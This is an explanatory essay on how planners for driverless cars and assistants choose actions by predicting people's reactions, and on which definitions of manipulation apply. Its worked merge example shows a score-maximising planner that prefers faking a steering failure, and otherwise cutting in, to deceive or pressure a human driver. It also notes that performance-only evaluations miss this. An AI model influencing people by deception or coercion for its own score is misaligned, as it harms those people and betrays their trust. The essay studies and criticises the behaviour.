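# Coordination and manipulation when an AI plans through people's reactions

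## How a machine plans through another person's choices

Interaction-aware planning is a family of methods in which a machine chooses its actions partly for how people will respond to them, so its plan depends on decisions that other people make. Driverless cars are the standard example. A car that has to join a busy lane can edge towards it if it predicts that the driver behind will slow down and leave room. Similarly, a software assistant can phrase its advice so that the user chooses one option over another.

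The machine in such a case is an *agent*, a system that picks actions to raise a score. *Influence* is a change in what a person does, believes or wants that an agent's action causes and that raises the agent's score. The term is morally neutral. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) restricts it in much the same way, counting a change in someone's behaviour as influence only when it helps the robot. The same planning method can produce both coordination and manipulation. *Coordination* is influence that helps people and machines fit their actions together and that passes certain tests of acceptability. *Manipulation* is influence that wrongs the person influenced, though philosophers disagree about what the wrong consists in.

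### Why a cautious car gets stuck

A conventional planner first forecasts where each nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a path that avoids them. The forecast doesn't depend on which path the car chooses. If the lane is dense and the forecast has every vehicle continuing at its present speed, every path into the lane ends in a predicted collision, so the car stops. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) calls this failure by its usual name, the freezing robot problem. Drivers often make room for a car that starts to move over, but the forecast can't include that response, so the car keeps waiting even when moving over would open a gap.

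The alternative to treating human drivers as moving obstacles goes back to Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016). In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, they built a planner that accounts for how a car's actions change what nearby drivers do. Their poster for the paper compares the two planners in one highway scene. The planner that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while the planner that predicts reactions merges ahead because it predicts that the human will brake. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) extended this work in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They acknowledge that treating drivers as obstacles is physically safe, but argue that it makes cars defensive and opaque. They report that the car that predicts reactions drives more efficiently.

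### The nested problem

The fullest account of the method is a doctoral dissertation, Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. It starts with a *state* $s$, which holds the physical situation of both vehicles: position, heading and speed. At each time step the robot car takes an action $a_R$ and the human driver takes an action $a_H$, each a combination of steering and acceleration, and a rule $f$ gives the next state:

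$$s^{t+1} = f(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t)$$

Each side also has an *objective*, or reward function, which it tries to maximise. The car's objective $R_R$ adds up its reward over the next $N$ steps for making progress towards the goal, keeping its distance from other cars and staying on the road. The driver's objective $R_H$ does the same for the driver. Each objective depends on the actions of both the car and the driver.

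What the car lacks is the driver's next action. The *human model* $g$ fills the gap by predicting, for each action the car might take, how the driver will respond. In Sadigh's version the driver gives the best reply available:

$$g(s, a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} R_H(s, a_R, a_H)$$

The car then looks for the action that scores best once the reply has come in:

$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R} R_R\big(s, a_R, g(s, a_R)\big)$$

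This is one optimisation inside another. Before the software can score a candidate action, it has to work out how the driver would respond. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, treats this extra step as the drawback of the approach. The obstacle planner is the special case in which $g$ returns the same answer whatever the car does.

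To solve the problem in something close to real time, Sadigh uses a search that follows the slope of the car's score. The slope has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{da_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial a_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial a_H}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_R}$$

The first part is the action's direct effect on the car's score, such as the gain from moving half a metre nearer the lane it needs. The second part is the action's effect through the driver, which is how much the car's score depends on the driver's behaviour multiplied by how much the action changes that behaviour. The car's influence on the driver enters the plan only through this second part, which an obstacle planner lacks.

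There is no ready formula for $g$, but its slope can still be had. At the driver's best reply, a small change in the driver's action makes no difference to $R_H$, so $\partial R_H/\partial a_H = 0$. That stays true as the car's action varies, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial a_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial a_H\,\partial a_R}$$

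The term in brackets measures how sharply the driver's objective falls on either side of the best reply. A driver who strongly prefers one speed has a steep peak and responds much less than one who is nearly indifferent. Other things equal, the search therefore relies most on influencing people where their choices are easiest to change. The search is also local, so it finds the best plan near its starting point and may miss a better one elsewhere.

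#### Who moves first

Two drivers who each try to anticipate the other are playing a game in the mathematical sense. Sadigh begins with the general version, in which neither driver knows the other's objective, but abandons it for practical reasons. Nobody can compute its solutions for continuous steering and acceleration, and people in traffic do not reason that way. The solutions would also be equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither driver gains by changing only their own, and it is unclear which of several to select.

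The best-reply model turns this into a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first, knowing that the other will give its best reply. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) states that this assumes the car has access to the driver's objective, and that the driver only responds and never tries to change the car's plan.

Making the car the leader is a bigger assumption than it looks. Merging is somewhat like chicken, the game that Shirado and colleagues (2023) use in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road, and the first to swerve gives up the road. Each would like to be the one who has visibly committed to going straight, and the model assumes that the car already has. It leaves out drivers who close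 the gap on purpose to show that the car will not push in, and Sadigh concedes that it would fail in adversarial settings.

*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) relaxes parts of the model. Its driver sees only the car's current action at each step and responds noisily, so the planner works with probabilities of different responses. Sadigh's driver instead responds to the car's whole plan over the horizon. The dissertation first has the driver respond to an *estimate* of that plan, extrapolated from what the car has done so far, and then assumes that the estimate is correct, on the ground that a few seconds are easy to extrapolate. This assumption keeps deception out of the model. Without it, $g$ becomes a response to what the driver believes the car is about to do, and the car's actions can change that belief too.

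#### Replanning

The car plans $N$ steps ahead, executes only the first, checks where everyone now is, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. It keeps the computation short and corrects some prediction errors. If the driver was expected to brake but didn't, the next plan takes that into account. Replanning does not correct $R_H$, which stays fixed even though real drivers adapt. Sagheb and colleagues warn that after several such merges, a driver may speed up to block the car.

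### Learning a driver's objective from recorded driving

No driver could write down $R_H$, so *inverse reinforcement learning* infers it from a record of what somebody did, by finding an objective under which those actions make sense. Sadigh describes driving by five features: distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the robot car, measured by a bell-shaped function stretched along that car's heading. The driver's reward at each moment is a weighted sum of these features, and the learning algorithm finds the weights.

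Since people do not drive perfectly, the method assumes only that they choose better actions more often:

$$P(a_H \mid s, w) = \frac{\exp\big(R_H(s, a_R, a_H)\big)}{\int \exp\big(R_H(s, a_R, \tilde a_H)\big)\, d\tilde a_H}$$

The learner then picks the weights $w$ that make the recorded driving most probable. Suppose drivers can either let a signalling car in or hold their speed, and recordings show them letting it in 73 times out of 100. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1, so letting the car in must be worth about one unit more to these drivers than holding their speed.

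The resulting model is a compact description of drivers' behaviour, and it doesn't show why they behave that way. A driver who is glad to make room and one who is afraid of being hit both yield, and the recordings look alike. In Sadigh's feature list, only the fifth feature involves the robot car. The other four concern the driver's own position, speed and heading. The car can therefore influence this modelled driver only through the driver's wish to avoid a crash, even when the result looks like courtesy.

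The weights also reflect only the people whose driving was recorded. Sadigh's came from a single driver, in a simulator where several autonomous cars followed precomputed routes, and the planner then assumed that everyone drove like that person. Sadigh acknowledges in the dissertation that some drivers are more aggressive and would not brake for a merging car. One response is to have the car test each driver's style. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, the car does this with probing actions, such as nudging into a driver's lane.

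### What the planner did with real drivers

Sadigh and colleagues ran the planner in three scenes. On a highway, with the two vehicles in separate lanes, the robot car merged in front of the human to make the human slow down. With the human behind it in the same lane, it blocked two lanes so that the human would move into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly, and the human went first. Nobody had hand-coded these manoeuvres, and the software contained no model of communication. Backing up looks like a polite gesture, but the optimiser arrived at it because a driver who avoids collisions will go once the other car is out of the way.

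Nobody hand-coded the car's actions, but the researchers did choose the effect it should have on the human driver, and the optimiser worked out how to produce it. In the control condition, the car's objective rewarded avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a term for the effect they wanted. To slow the human down, they added the negative of the square of the human's speed. To make the human change lanes, they added a term for the human's sideways position.

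The paper's abstract also mentions a case without that help, in which the car merges in front of a human simply to reach its own goal faster. This case matters more to anyone who has to judge such a system, because an engineer reading the car's objective line by line would find nothing in it about making another person brake.

For the user study Sadigh recruited ten people, two women and eight men, all with a driving licence and at least two years' experience. They drove a car in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The hypothesis was that the robot car would get its chosen effect from real people as well as from simulated ones, and it held in all three scenes:

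- In the first, drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the car planned to slow them: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001.
- In the second, the car's objective had a significant effect on lateral position: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001. Drivers went further left than in the control condition when the car aimed for left (p < 0.0001) and further right when it aimed for right (p < 0.001).
- At the junction, significantly more drivers crossed first when the car planned for it: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001.

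An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them. Values this large make chance an implausible explanation, but they do not give the size of the effect in metres per second. The many observations also come from only ten people, in a simulator where a crash hurts nobody. The real drivers' behaviour shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than that of the simulated driver who matched the model exactly. Sadigh lists the simple simulator and the short planning horizon as limitations, and the restriction to a single human driver as the biggest one. Still, a model based on one person's driving was good enough to influence ten others, which suggests that a planner does not need to understand people very well to influence them.

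### The merge example

An invented example shows what the method does and does not rule out. A driverless car is trying to merge into a busy lane as another driver approaches in that lane. The car can wait for a gap, signal and edge over so that the driver has time to respond, cut in sharply, or weave to pretend its steering has failed so that the driver drops back in alarm. Each pair of numbers gives the seconds gained or lost by the car and then by the driver, and a crash counts as a loss of 50 seconds for each.

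| The car's move | If the driver yields | If the driver holds speed | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | no need to yield | (0, 0) | holds |
| Signal and edge over | (4, -1) | (-2, -2) | yields |
| Cut in | (6, -4) | (-50, -50) | yields |
| Pretend to be out of control | (7, -3) | (-1, 0) | yields, in the belief that holding means a crash |

An obstacle planner assumes that the driver holds. In that column, the car would get 0, -2, -50 and -1, so it waits, and in steady traffic it keeps waiting.

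A planner with a human model first predicts how the person will respond. A driver faced with the signal loses one second by yielding and two by holding, so the driver yields. Faced with the cut-in, the driver loses 4 by yielding and 50 by holding, and yields again. When the car pretends to have a steering fault, the driver compares a loss of 3 from yielding with a crash that would never happen. The steering is fine, and if the driver held, the car would fall back into its own lane a second worse off and the driver would lose nothing. The driver would hold if they knew this, but they don't, so a $g$ that accurately predicts behaviour will predict yielding.

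The four moves are therefore worth 0, 4, 6 and 7 to the car. A planner that counts only its own score picks the pretence, which is worth 7. If the designers notice and remove that option, the same planner cuts in, which is worth 6, and the driver loses four seconds instead of three.

The ranking also depends on who commits first. If the driver could commit to holding whatever the car did, the car's best response would be to wait, and the driver would lose nothing.

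Accounting for uncertainty about the driver can deter the planner from cutting in dangerously, but it does little to deter bluffing. If one driver in 28 fails to react to a cut-in, the car's expected score drops from 6 to 4, the same score it gets by signalling to a driver who yields. At any higher failure rate, signalling is better. Planners do misjudge how others will react. In the on-ramp tests of *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), planners that predicted others' reactions too optimistically collided in 15 to 25% of runs, while a rival that overestimated the risk drove too conservatively. A failed bluff loses the car only one second, so bluffing still scores higher than a successful signal as long as fewer than three drivers in eight call the bluff.

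The noisy model from inverse reinforcement learning further weakens the case for signalling. If one second counts as one unit of reward, a driver who would lose only one extra second by refusing to yield will yield to the signal about 73% of the time, which cuts the car's expected score for signalling to 2.4. A driver who expects to be hit yields almost every time. Signalling is less reliable in this model because it leaves the driver something close to a free choice.

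None of this counts against planning through people's reactions in itself. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the same leader-follower structure for a road network. The planner chooses routes for the autonomous cars that reduce congestion for everybody, given that human drivers will react in their own interest. Few people would object to that, although the equation has the same form as the one that selected the fake steering failure.

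The usual evaluation would not reveal the difference either. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) observe in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* that most research evaluates new controllers on performance measures such as collision avoidance and lane-keeping efficiency, and largely overlooks the human side of the encounter. The pretence would score very well on those measures because the merge is quick and avoids contact. A designer can add a courtesy term, which penalizes leaving the driver worse off than a stated baseline, but someone must first decide that the driver's loss counts and choose the baseline.

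The planner represents the four moves as four values of $a_R$, each with a score, and nothing in the mathematics marks any of them as wrong. Most people would say that the faked loss of control wrongs the driver and that the signal does not. Many would hesitate over the cut-in, which deceives nobody but burdens the driver more. What makes an influence wrong?

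## Choosing a definition of manipulation

Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and the merge example shows how their definitions differ. Under some, only the faked steering failure counts as manipulation. Under others, the cut-in does too, and under two of those, so does the polite signal. An assessor therefore has to choose a definition before examining the system.

Defining manipulation as influence that wrongs somebody doesn't help much, because it gives the assessor nothing to look for in a driving log or a chat transcript. The philosopher Allen Wood prefers definitions that pick out objective facts about a situation. Most philosophers share that preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). The survey separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of when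 and why manipulation is wrong, since a good answer to one may be little help with the other.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion gives people reasons and leaves the decision with them. Wood defines coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice. A robbery victim can still think clearly, which is why they hand over the wallet. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between persuasion and coercion, but plenty of harmless influence also falls between them. For example, people don't call it manipulation when someone dresses up for a job interview, even though the outfit gives the interviewer almost no evidence about how they usually look.

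Deception means trying to make someone believe something you think is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can also use true statements. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real, recent crashes.

A *nudge* changes how a choice looks without forbidding any option or altering its price by much. A surgeon who gives a 90% survival rate will probably get more consents than one who gives the equivalent 10% fatality rate. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, having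 to list some option first doesn't entitle an AI assistant to choose the order by what makes users buy. Whether a particular nudge manipulates depends on the psychological mechanism behind it, and philosophers haven't agreed on which mechanisms are manipulative.

### Hidden influence and the guilt trip

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The definition is appealing because people can weigh or resist an attempt to steer them only if they know about it. It also explains why people worry about online platforms, which know a lot about their users but show them little of how they use that knowledge. In the merge example, the pretence counts as manipulation because the driver sees the car weaving but doesn't know that the weaving is meant to influence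 them. The signal and the cut-in don't count, because both are in plain view.

But some manipulation is open too. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel extremely guilty. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike hides nothing, and Janice may know exactly what he is doing, yet most people would call this manipulation. In another of Klenk's cases, a worker tries to beat a recovering alcoholic to a promotion by openly tempting her to drink.

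Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply, unconvincingly, that Mike coerced Janice if she couldn't resist, and that she was persuaded by bad reasons if she could have resisted but didn't. Mike left her free to go to New York, so he didn't coerce her in Wood's sense. And saying that she was persuaded by bad reasons comes close to describing what Mike did wrong, because he chose those reasons for their effect.

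Klenk also has an objection that doesn't rest on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on how alert the target is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it, although he did exactly what he does to every other customer. Such a definition invites people to blame victims for failing to notice, and it gives regulators an excuse to educate the public and leave the sellers alone. A defender could define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence instead, but Susser and colleagues reject that version.

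Defining manipulation as hidden influence creates a practical problem for an assessor. If one user in ten notices a trick in a chatbot's message, the definition implies that the message manipulates the other nine but not that user. Hiddenness is still good evidence of manipulation, but a system doesn't pass just because it influences people openly.

### Reason bypassed and reason misled

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The textbook example is a subliminal message that gets viewers to drink Coke without thinking about it. Such messages probably don't work that way, and a definition that requires bypassing reason completely is too narrow anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics commonly called manipulative, including peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement), and none of them completely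 bypasses the target's thinking.

On a strict reading of this account, no move in the merge example would count as manipulation either. Sadigh's planner models the driver as someone who will work out the best available reply. It relies on the driver's reasoning just as a chess player relies on the opponent seeing a threat.

If we loosen the account to cover any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking count as manipulation, and so does a parent asking a child how it would feel to be on the receiving end. We can exclude these examples by counting fitting emotions as reasons, but then we have to say which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is almost the same question the definition was supposed to answer.

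Robert Noggle's 1996 account is more useful because it focuses on the influence's effect on the person's mind. In his view, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move them away from these ideals. The best example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The faked steering failure fits just as well, since it produces a false belief and a baseless fear.

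Philosophers disagree about whose standards determine whether a state of mind is faulty. Noggle's early version used the influencer's own. In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel very guilty, so on that version he isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, so the answer depends on whether Janice's situation warrants so much guilt. A driving planner has no opinions about which emotions suit which occasions, so only the objective standard can apply to it.

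Nagging is the counterexample, because a teenager can ask for a new phone forty times without causing any false belief or misplaced feeling. The definition also doesn't cover the cut-in, because the driver is right to think that holding speed means a crash.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account repairs some of this. Renzo argues that manipulators leave a person's reasoning in working order and exploit it, so that the person falls short in responding to the reasons they have. This describes the pretence very well, because the driver reasons correctly from a false picture and gives up three seconds that they had no reason to give up. Renzo's account still needs to specify whether the reasons that count are the person's reasons as they see them or the reasons they really have, and whether moral reasons are included.

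### Pressure, and the driver who has no good options

Nagging and emotional blackmail look like forms of pressure, in which the influencer attaches a penalty to refusal, but a milder one than in coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in 1986. A doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

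In the merge example, a driver who holds speed loses nothing while the other car waits, but loses two seconds once it signals and edges over. If any such penalty for refusing were enough for manipulation, ordinary signalling on a busy road would count. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition avoids this by counting pressure only when it plays on a supposed weakness in the target. Most writers in this tradition claim only that *some* manipulation is pressure, which allows for cases like a conjuror's misdirection that involve none.

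The cut-in leaves the driver only one acceptable option, which is to lose four seconds rather than fifty in a crash. This is coercion by Wood's definition, so a test only for manipulation, narrowly defined, could pass the most dangerous of the four moves.

An example from Rudinow helps explain the difference between the cut-in and the pretence. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes it and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist there doesn't believe it, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has tampered with the officer's beliefs, as the pretence does with the driver's. He has changed the psychiatrist's situation so that she must do what he wants, as the cut-in does to the driver. Some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, prefer to reserve the word "manipulation" for tampering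 with beliefs. A designer doesn't need to settle how to use the word, provided that some test catches both kinds of treatment.

Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" fits the cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Nagging may work this way, but the cut-in doesn't, because a driver who brakes to avoid a collision isn't making a mistake.

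### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk moves the test from the target to the influencer. On this view, someone manipulates a person when they try to get that person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons there are for it. Mike might have excellent reasons to worry about New York, but he used guilt because it works, and would have done so whether or not Janice learned anything about the city from it. Klenk's later wording, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, is that the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain the choice of means.

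Klenk's view suits machines because it requires no malice or secret plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones raise engagement. It may end up with designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. One could conclude that manipulation never needed intent, that the algorithm only does something *like* manipulating, or that the designer is responsible for not taking enough care. On Klenk's view, the algorithm counts as manipulative because nothing in its selection rule favours designs that inform the user.

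Under this definition, every move Sadigh's planner makes that works through the driver is manipulation too. The planner ranks actions by the car's score and is indifferent to whether the driver learns anything true. The merge example shows this clearly. The planner would signal if signalling scored best, but among the four options it chooses the pretence, which scores seven points to the signal's four. Awkwardly, the definition also counts the planner's signals as manipulation, even though they tell the driver exactly what is about to happen.

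This is not a problem for Klenk's account, which is deliberately neutral about right and wrong. Parents steer small children without caring whether the method is instructive, and Klenk suspects this is often fine. Carelessness is therefore a fault in how an agent chooses, and we need a separate argument to show that a given choice wronged anybody. The account also suggests a good experiment, which is to offer an agent an informative route and an uninformative one and see whether it ever gives anything up to take the informative one.

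### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues concentrate on systems that manipulate although nobody designed them to. They propose four axes for describing such behaviour:

- *Incentives*: whether changing a person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
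- *Covertness*: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm*: whether the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the action.

Carroll and colleagues don't think any single criterion is enough to define manipulation. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but never do so because it lacks the data or ability. In principle, a system with random settings could also manipulate someone by chance, without any incentive to. Incentives still matter most for prevention, because Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn to come from training incentives, which designers can change.

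Intent is hard to measure, and nobody has agreed on how much of it an act needs to count as manipulation. But a definition that leaves intent out would cover a system that, while still exploring, does something covert, harmful and well rewarded exactly once. Calling that manipulation seems too harsh.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, an influence that people know about is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't. The guilt trip fits neither category. Janice knows what her father is doing and doesn't welcome it, but he hasn't reduced her options to one, as coercion requires under the definition the paper cites from Wood. It is also unclear *what* a person must be unaware of. Most users of a recommender system know that it exists but not how it was trained.

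Deciding whether a system has harmed people requires comparing them with some baseline, and every choice of baseline involves a value judgement. One baseline is how people were before they used the system, but people change anyway, and a news service that informs its readers changes them for the better. Another is how people would have changed without the system, but they might have become more polarised, which may not be a standard worth protecting. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

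When the planner sets out to work through other people's reactions, the axes of incentive and intent no longer distinguish one active move from another. All three of the car's active moves raise its score by changing what the driver does, and the software picks each of them by calculating that change, so incentive and intent are present in the signal as much as in the pretence. Covertness and harm do distinguish the moves, but the worst move is different on each axis. The pretence is the only covert move, while the cut-in does the most harm compared with a car that waits, at four seconds, followed by the pretence at three and the signal at one.

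### Doing without a single definition

Some recent writers in philosophy have given up looking for a precise definition of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lack of transparency, with no sharp boundary and no feature that every case shares. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, since a good deal of tact would count as manipulation. Cass Sunstein, also in 2025, doubted that a precise definition is available but still proposed a legal right against manipulation, arguing that the law can work with an approximate definition. Sophie Gibert had gone further in 2023, arguing that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, and that its being manipulation adds nothing to the wrong.

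Work on robots gives another reason not to rely on one definition for every product. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, review evidence that a physical body can make an artificial agent more persuasive, although the findings on trust are mixed. They suggest that people may read intention or care into a robot's personalised behaviour and so become easier to influence. The same words could then have a different effect from a robot than from a screen.

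Barnhill's 2022 proposal is the most usable for an assessor. The assessor identifies the specific feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then asks whether influence with that feature is a problem. This lets the assessor check for a false belief separately from consent, for example, and report that an action failed one check and passed the other. The proposal doesn't include a way to weigh the results, so anyone who adopts it must defend their weighting openly. That still seems better than leaving the weighting implicit in a definition.

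An action that fails a check may still be justified. On a common view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. If the car's passenger were having a heart attack, the pretence might be justified, but only if signalling wouldn't have got the car into the lane. Harm to the target can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation, because people object to being manipulated even when it benefits them.

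### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have had to choose a wording. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission issued non-binding draft guidelines two days later, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July 2025.

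The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists several conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. First, someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work below conscious awareness, for instance through images shown too briefly to register. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Deceptive techniques subvert a person's choice in ways they don't notice, or notice but can't resist.

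The Act's preamble extends the ban to people who recognise a technique but cannot resist it, so EU law doesn't follow the hidden-influence account. An open guilt trip could fall under the ban if it met the other conditions. A chatbot that makes things up doesn't fall under it, provided the company has warned users that this can happen.

Next, the technique must have the *objective or the effect* of materially distorting behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to do this. The word "effect" was added later, which makes "purposefully" a little odd. The guidelines resolve this by applying the ban even where the company intended no harm, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent it. This comes close to the idea that a careless designer is responsible for a manipulative algorithm.

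The distortion must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not have made without the technique. EU consumer law has a similar test, which a practice meets if it could sway an average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the average-consumer standard may be little help when a system writes each message for one particular reader.

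Finally, the behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm* to that person or somebody else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether effects build up. The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

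The faked steering failure shows how high this threshold is, leaving aside how far the Act applies to vehicles that other EU rules already cover. The technique is deceptive, and the driver makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, but they lose only three seconds. A large fleet could delay a million drivers by three seconds each and still stay within the law, because the effect on each individual must be significant. The result changes if drivers who brake in alarm are reasonably likely to cause collisions behind them. A shopping assistant that gets a user to sign a ruinous loan by inventing a deadline uses much the same trick, but it easily meets the harm condition.

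Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised undefined terms in the Parliament's draft of June 2023 and proposed definitions that use incentives, intent and covertness to identify manipulative techniques. They also wanted the law to protect preferences as well as behaviour, since a system could change what someone wants now and profit from it much later. The enacted text still doesn't define "subliminal" or "purposefully manipulative", and the guidelines that fill the gap are not binding. The guidelines partly address preferences, since they extend the rule on subliminal techniques to how people form values and opinions.

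Franklin and colleagues propose that an informed decision requires, among other things, the absence of manipulation. That becomes circular if the law identifies forbidden manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries instead that a chatbot could worsen someone's mental state over months of conversations, each of which seems insignificant. An assessor who samples single messages would have serious difficulty detecting this. Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts that it will prevent harm of this kind. Labels that tell users they are talking to a machine may not help either, and Krook cites evidence that they can deepen trust.

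The EU amended the Act in July 2026, postponing obligations for high-risk systems. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force and expanded the list of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The additions, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They do not help define manipulation.

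### What two developers ask of their own models

Companies that train AI models also write rules for them, and these can cover much smaller wrongs than the Act does. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Its rule on manipulation mostly concerns the means of influence. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound argument, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. The constitution also treats reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency.

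The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec address manipulation in terms of the assistant's goals. They prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis.

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user who wants to log off that it will be lonely without them. Under Anthropic's rule, an assessor would ask whether this appeal to the user's sympathy is accurate and relevant. The rule can apply to guilt trips because it covers open appeals as well as hidden ones. Under the OpenAI wording, the assessor would first have to identify the agenda. If the chatbot has learned to prolong conversations for their own sake, the rule applies fairly directly. If the company running the service asked for longer conversations, the agenda is arguably the company's, and the assessor would need other rules.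 However, a rule about goals can cover a one-sided selection of true and relevant facts, which is hard to fault by checking each fact separately.

Both documents give an assessor something to test a model against, but neither is evidence of how a model behaves. Each requires different evidence, as do the philosophical accounts and the Act.

| Standard | What an assessor must show | Merge moves that fail |
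|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The person was unaware of the influence and could not easily have discovered it | Pretence |
| Bypassed reason, read strictly | The influence worked without the person's deliberation | None |
| Trickery | The influence produced a false belief, a misplaced emotion or another faulty state of mind | Pretence |
| Pressure | The agent attached a cost to refusal, short of coercion | Signal; also the cut-in, unless it counts as coercion |
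| Carelessness (Klenk) | The agent chose its method without regard to whether it would reveal the person's reasons | Signal, cut-in and pretence, if the planner counts only its own score |
| Four axes (Carroll and colleagues), if all must hold | An incentive, intent, covertness, and harm against a stated comparison | Pretence |
| Article 5(1)(a) | A listed technique that materially distorts behaviour, impairs an informed decision and makes significant harm at least reasonably likely | None, unless a collision is reasonably likely |
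| Anthropic's constitution | The influence exploited a psychological weakness, or appealed to emotion or self-interest in an inaccurate or irrelevant way | Pretence, by analogy |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | The assistant steered the user in pursuit of its own agenda | Pretence, by analogy; the cut-in is arguable |

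## Finding where a plan depends on changing a person

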